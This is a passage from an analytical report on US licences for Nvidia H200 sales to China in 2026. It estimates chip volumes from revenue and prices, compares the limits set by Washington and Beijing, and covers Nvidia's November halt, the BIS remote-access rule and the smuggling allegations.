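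It is less clear how the condition would protect Chinese chipmakers. Training a model on H200s in Hong Kong would reduce ByteDance's need for Huawei's chips as much as training it on H200s in mainland China. The condition does keep mainland data centres free for Chinese processors. It may also discourage companies from using H200s to serve mainland customers, if Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad apply to Hong Kong.

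The more important effect is probably on quantity. Goel relays the Financial Times' warning that Hong Kong's limited data-centre capacity and power could make it hard to install many chips. Suppose a company brought 10,000 of its 75,000 H200s to the mainland and wanted to run the other 65,000 in Hong Kong. At SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.37 kilowatts per chip for the whole site, it would need about 89 megawatts:

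65,000 × 1.37 kilowatts ≈ 89 megawatts

Ten companies doing the same would need about 890 megawatts, enough for one of the world's largest AI data centres, and the city has little room to build one. Beijing could therefore tell companies they were free to use their American allowances, knowing they could install only a fraction of the chips.

### Demand that the official route did not meet

Prices in the unofficial market show how far supply fell short of demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. At roughly 6.5 yuan to the dollar, that is about $115,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

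EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gives a lower price from a university tender. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $67,000) each. The university is on the US Entity List, so the January rule would not have allowed a licensed sale to it. The tender result does not show where the cards came from or whether the supplier delivered them.

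Chinese companies also turned to weaker Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export controls, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If Beijing allowed the orders, its caution about the H200 would look less like part of a general campaign against Nvidia. The orders also showed that these companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, which weakens the case that the US licence conditions alone had deterred buyers.

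### How many H200s Nvidia sold

Nvidia publishes its revenue but not the number of H200s it sells to China, so any estimate of that number depends on the assumed price. The earlier price estimates were about $28,900 per chip, or $38,500 if Nvidia passed the US government's fee on to its customers.

On 26 August Kress told investors that the H200 had brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) puts data-centre revenue at $89 billion, so H200 sales to China were below $890 million. At $28,900 each, that is fewer than 31,000 chips. The roughly 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received would have cost about $580 million, which is below $890 million even if Nvidia counted all of them in that quarter.

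Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its forecast for the next quarter. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the three months to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was forty times what the H20 had earned under its August 2025 licences, but only 2.2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

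The number of chips that $2.4 billion would buy varies widely with the price:

| Price per chip | Basis for the price | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $28,900 | Forecast of the US government's fee | 83,000 |
| $38,500 | The same, with the fee passed on to the buyer | 62,000 |
| $67,000 | University tender in October | 36,000 |
| $115,000 | Asking price for an eight-chip server in late October | 21,000 |

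The two higher prices are poor guides to what Nvidia charged because they come from resellers during a chip shortage, and the last one is for a complete server. A year earlier, before prices tripled, the same server would have cost about $38,000 per chip, close to the price in the second row. The best estimate is therefore between 62,000 and 83,000 chips.

That range could still be too high or too low. Kress spoke of "Hopper data centre products", a category that includes the H20 as well as the H200. Nvidia often sells its chips on boards of eight, which cost more than the chips alone, so the same revenue would represent fewer chips. Revenue also measures sales rather than arrivals on the mainland. If Kress counted Hong Kong as part of China, as Kessler did, some of the chips may have stayed there.

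The estimate is roughly compatible with the Reuters reporting of "several" companies, since six to eight companies would account for it at 10,000 chips each. On that estimate, Nvidia sold about as many H200s to all of China in its best quarter as its licence would have let it sell to Alibaba alone.

### The chips Nvidia held for China

While it waited for Beijing, Nvidia had to decide how many H200s to make. It reportedly had about 700,000 in stock around the end of 2025, and by late January Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, according to TRT World. Nvidia had moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, but in March it restarted H200 production for China after receiving several US approvals and, according to Goel, new orders from Chinese customers.

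Those orders were of little use without Beijing's approval. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock in August, mainly for Chinese customers. In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland.

These three figures count different things, so they do not show that Nvidia sold 200,000 chips and then made 100,000 more. The first figure may include stock for buyers in other countries. The Financial Times counted chips that Nvidia held, while Reuters counted chips in one place, whoever owned them. None of the reports gives the number of chips that Nvidia made after the restart.

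Nvidia's revenue does suggest that customers had not yet bought most of the chips in Hong Kong. At $28,900 each, they would be worth about $17 billion:

600,000 × $28,900 ≈ $17.3 billion

Nvidia's H200 sales to China in the two quarters to 25 October came to less than $3.3 billion, so most of the stock probably still belonged to Nvidia, or to distributors that had not yet paid for it. If the chips had passed through the United States, as the licences require, the importer would have paid duty of about $7,200 on each, or $4.3 billion in all, before knowing whether Beijing would let them in. The size of that risk is some reason to be cautious about the stock figure, which comes from two unnamed people.

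The stock was also slightly larger than the 579,868 H200s that BIS had approved by 11 May. If the Reuters figure is right, some of the chips must have moved under later licences. BIS did issue more licences, and by July it had approved a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne.

### Which government's limit was lower

The table compares the two governments' limits on Nvidia's H200 with the chips buyers received. It leaves out AMD's MI325X because none of the reports says how many Beijing allowed.

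| Date in 2026 | US approvals | Beijing's permission | Deliveries | Limit that held sales back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | None known | None | None | Both governments |
| 28 January | None known | More than 400,000 for three companies | None | US licensing |
| Mid-May | 579,868 | No imports in practice | None | Beijing |
| Mid-July | 579,868 and some later licences | A planned total, possibly below 200,000 | "Very few" | Beijing |
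| Mid-August | The same | About 10,000 each for two companies on the mainland, and use in Hong Kong | About 20,000 | Beijing on the mainland, power and space in Hong Kong |
| 25 October | The same | Small batches, with no large-volume imports | About 62,000 to 83,000 sold in the quarter | Beijing on the mainland, power and space in Hong Kong |

US licensing was tighter than China's own limits only at the end of January, and perhaps for a few weeks afterwards. If Beijing had stood by its approval of 400,000 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the US limit of 75,000 per company would have cut their purchases by nearly half. By the time BIS had issued their licences, Beijing was allowing each company far fewer than 75,000. On the mainland, no company is reported to have received more than about 10,000 H200s through the official route. In Hong Kong, Beijing let companies use more of their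 US allowances, but they were likely to run short of electricity and floor space well before they reached 75,000.

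## November and December 2026: Nvidia stops shipping

In November 2026 Nvidia stopped sending licensed H200s to China. That month the company also lost and regained its chief executive, and the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 9 November | Nvidia limits how much of their capacity its cloud partners may rent to Chinese companies |
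| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns, and Colette Kress becomes interim chief executive |
| 16 November | BIS releases a rule on remote access to AI chips |
| 17 November | Kress says Nvidia is no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee publishes the licensing records |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
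| 26 November | News outlets report that Nvidia has blocked server shipments to four South-East Asian countries |
| 3 December | Huang testifies at a Senate hearing |

Kress announced the halt one day after the government released its rule and two days before the committee published the licensing records. Public reaction to the records therefore cannot have caused the halt, although Nvidia may have known that they were about to be published.

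### Nvidia's limit on its cloud partners

When Chinese developers could not buy an Nvidia chip, they often rented it from "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power. By early November Nvidia was demanding that these partners do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). It would not sell to a company that rented more than half of its chips to Chinese firms.

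Nvidia was limiting a proportion, which is much looser than limiting a number. A neocloud with 200,000 chips could still rent 100,000 of them to a single Chinese developer, more than the 75,000 the developer could buy under a US licence. It could also keep all its Chinese customers if it found enough non-Chinese customers.

Even so, Nvidia was asking for more than the law then seemed to require. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Nvidia may have been preparing for a change. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was close to finishing a rule against such rentals.

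### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. The relationship became an export policy issue because Megaspeed had rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and US officials suspect the company of passing on restricted chips, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Some reports alleged that the former executive had ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes.

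Huang had been the leading advocate of selling to China. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His replacement, Kress, had been chief financial officer. Nvidia also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, and set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risks. Jones said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

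### The rule on remote access

The government released the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan.

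The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the site will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). In H200s, that is:

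12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A site with 760 H200s would draw about one megawatt. In about five months, it could supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training V3, so the rule still leaves room for useful research. But a site at the threshold would have only about 1% of the computing power of a full allowance of 75,000 H200s.

Data centres that operate as one system share a single threshold. Morrison Foerster describes these "linked" sites as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A cloud company therefore cannot divide one large cluster among several buildings and count each separately. It is less clear how the threshold would apply if a Chinese developer rented 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and trained one model across them, with the sites exchanging data only occasionally.

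The rule's introduction also leaves some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. One passage refers to computing power supplied to "companies" and another to access for "an entity". If the threshold applied to each customer, a data centre could give ten Chinese companies access to 700 H200s each. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's, which suggests that the firm expects BIS to add those customers together.

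BIS controls the shipment of the chip and looks at what the data centre will do with it, but the rule does not treat renting out a chip as an export in itself. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale after receiving the chips, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban large rentals outright. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. This could help ByteDance and Alibaba, but the exemption will be hard to police because a company can move chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

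Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the American chips it wants, although BIS could also put such a company on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

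Shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's findings. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

Exporters must now also get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them there. The government considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also tightens checks on foreign chip factories and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

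### What the rule does to the value of a cap

Before November, a company that had bought its 75,000 H200s could rent another 75,000 chips in Malaysia, and those could be Blackwells. ChinaTalk's central estimate puts rentals abroad at the equivalent of 1.03 million H200s, nearly 14 times the limit for one company.

If the new rule works, the cap on purchases will limit each company's total computing power much more tightly. A developer that wanted to add 75,000 rented H200s without a licence would need about 99 unlinked data centres, each just under the threshold, and could not combine them into anything like a single cluster of 75,000.

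The rule restricts training more than inference. At two boards per copy, 760 H200s could hold 47 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and a company could serve users in many countries from small, separate sites. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running their models abroad. Beijing's July plan, which reserved imported H200s for training, would fit that approach.

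Licensed H200s would then be worth more to Chinese companies, and the cap would matter more, because the H200s would replace chips the companies could no longer rent. If the rule cut foreign rentals by half, Chinese companies would lose the equivalent of 515,000 H200s, by ChinaTalk's estimate. Seven companies would have to buy their full 75,000-chip allowances from Nvidia to make up the loss.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips need not leave the country, so an export rule may not apply to them. American officials could easily inspect such a site, but a Chinese company with enough money could in principle train on more American chips there than the cap would let it buy for use in China.

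The rule could also affect Beijing's decisions on imports. Losing rented chips gives the Chinese government a reason to let more H200s in, but it also supports the argument that China cannot rely on American technology and should buy from Huawei instead. Beijing's first public response was to threaten countermeasures, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

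### What Nvidia said about the halt

Kress announced the halt on Nvidia's earnings call on 17 November. She said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter. She also said that its forecast included no more such sales and that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. She did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

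The forecast left out Chinese data-centre sales, as Nvidia's August forecast had. The new information was that shipments had already stopped.

Kress described what Nvidia was doing at the time, but Technopolis News wrote that Nvidia "will stop selling" the H200 in China, which implies a lasting decision. Kress's statement covered only licensed Hopper products, so it did not apply to the RTX Pro graphics cards that Chinese companies had ordered in large numbers.

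The halt's effect on the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong is also unclear. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under US law those chips have already arrived. Nvidia could stop sending more without deciding what to do with the ones in Hong Kong.

### Possible reasons for the halt

Beijing's import restrictions are one possible cause of the halt. Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to Hong Kong if hundreds of thousands were already waiting there. But Beijing was already restricting imports throughout the quarter in which Nvidia made its $2.4 billion of sales. The restrictions may explain why Nvidia expected few sales, but not why shipments stopped altogether in November, unless Beijing had also stopped approving small batches.

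Political pressure in Washington fits the timing better. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) linked the halt to "heightened scrutiny" of Nvidia's sales to China after the revelations about Huang. Nvidia announced its new board committee on national security the same day as the halt. A company expecting congressional investigations could easily decide that $2.4 billion a quarter, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, was not worth the trouble.

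The remote-access rule is a weaker explanation, because it doesn't revoke licences for sales to China, and those sales already needed a licence. But it requires exporters to investigate their customers' ownership more thoroughly, and Nvidia may have wanted to review all its China business at once. Nvidia reportedly did something similar in South-East Asia, blocking server shipments while it worked out how to comply.

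More than one of these could be true. Nvidia's public statements don't show which are, and nobody has reported that BIS ordered the company to stop.

### The alleged smuggling fronts

Two days after Kress's statement, Brian Mast released the licensing records and accused Nvidia of planning to sell through suspect intermediaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) that Nvidia had asked "to depend on possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help it sell to Chinese companies.

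The committee's wording is more cautious than it may sound. It used the word "possible", which leaves open whether the intermediaries had smuggled anything, and it referred to Nvidia's requests without saying whether BIS had approved them. Its statement doesn't name the companies or give the evidence against them. It also doesn't allege that Nvidia knew they were fronts, or that any licensed H200s had been diverted. Few had left the United States by the date of the BIS summary, so there had been little opportunity to divert them.

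The allegation still matters for the cap because BIS counts chips against the buyer named on the licence. If an intermediary sent 20,000 of Alibaba's 75,000 H200s to another company, BIS would still count all 75,000 against Alibaba, even if the other company had already used up its own allowance.

The January rule relies on Nvidia to catch this, but a front company that was not on any government list could pass the required checks. BIS itself would have to investigate the intermediary or check with the buyer that all the chips had arrived.

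Huang said in general terms at the Senate hearing that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Intermediaries may still have broken the rules, since a supplier can follow them and still sell to a company that deceives it.

### Huang's return and the Senate hearing

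Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), President Trump claimed credit, and the board said Huang's return posed no national security risk, citing information from the US government.

Nvidia did not quickly relax its controls after his return. That same week, reports appeared that the company had blocked shipments to South-East Asia (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). The halt covered AI servers for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

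At the hearing on 3 December, Huang apologised for falling short of Nvidia's standards of conduct. He also testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Lawmakers signalled that their investigation would continue.

Nanos and colleagues published their case for large-scale smuggling the next day. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is nearly 15 times the power of a site with 75,000 H200s, although the chips probably include many Blackwells, which do more work per watt.

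Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times as much as Taiwan says it ships there. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent first, so only China counts a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as a shipment from Taiwan to China. The servers from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers and far above the price of ordinary ones.

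The figures are good evidence that expensive servers reach China indirectly, but weaker evidence of how many of them arrive illegally, because the same trade category includes servers that need no licence. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies on SemiAnalysis's private sources. If it is roughly right, smuggling has given China far more computing power than the licensed H200 sales have.

### Shipments and licences in early December

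Nvidia appears not to have resumed H200 shipments to China by 5 December. Nanos and colleagues wrote that even with Huang back, "the status quo is not coming back", and that suppliers and banks were avoiding anything connected with China. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in South-East Asia that they cannot deliver servers already on order.

Some sellers of Nvidia chips have gone beyond both Nvidia's policy and the law. They have told neoclouds that they will not supply chips if any of the computing power will go to Chinese companies, two people told CNBC. For a neocloud with 10,000 H200s, the difference is large:

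| Restriction | H200s it could rent to Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's limit of half | 5,000 |
| The November rule, without a licence | About 760 |
| The sellers' condition | 0 |

Since the rule took effect, owners have put thousands of B300s, a Blackwell model, up for sale. Stan reports that rental prices for the chip fell by about 7% in a month. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business.

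The H200 licences are probably still valid. Their normal term has years to run, the November rule does not cancel them, and nobody has reported that BIS revoked them. Reuters thought the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement, but if the licences are still valid, Nvidia could resume shipping to the same buyers, in the same quantities, without new approvals. BIS could still revoke them, and the chip bills before Congress would make future approvals harder.

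AMD holds its own licences, so Nvidia's halt does not prevent it from delivering the roughly 300,000 MI325Xs that BIS approved, but there is no public sign that it has delivered many. Kress spoke only for Nvidia, but AMD faces the same Chinese import restrictions and much the same political risk. The AMD licences doubled ByteDance's and Tencent's allowances to 150,000 chips each, and they may now be the only licences under which a supplier is still willing to sell to the two companies.
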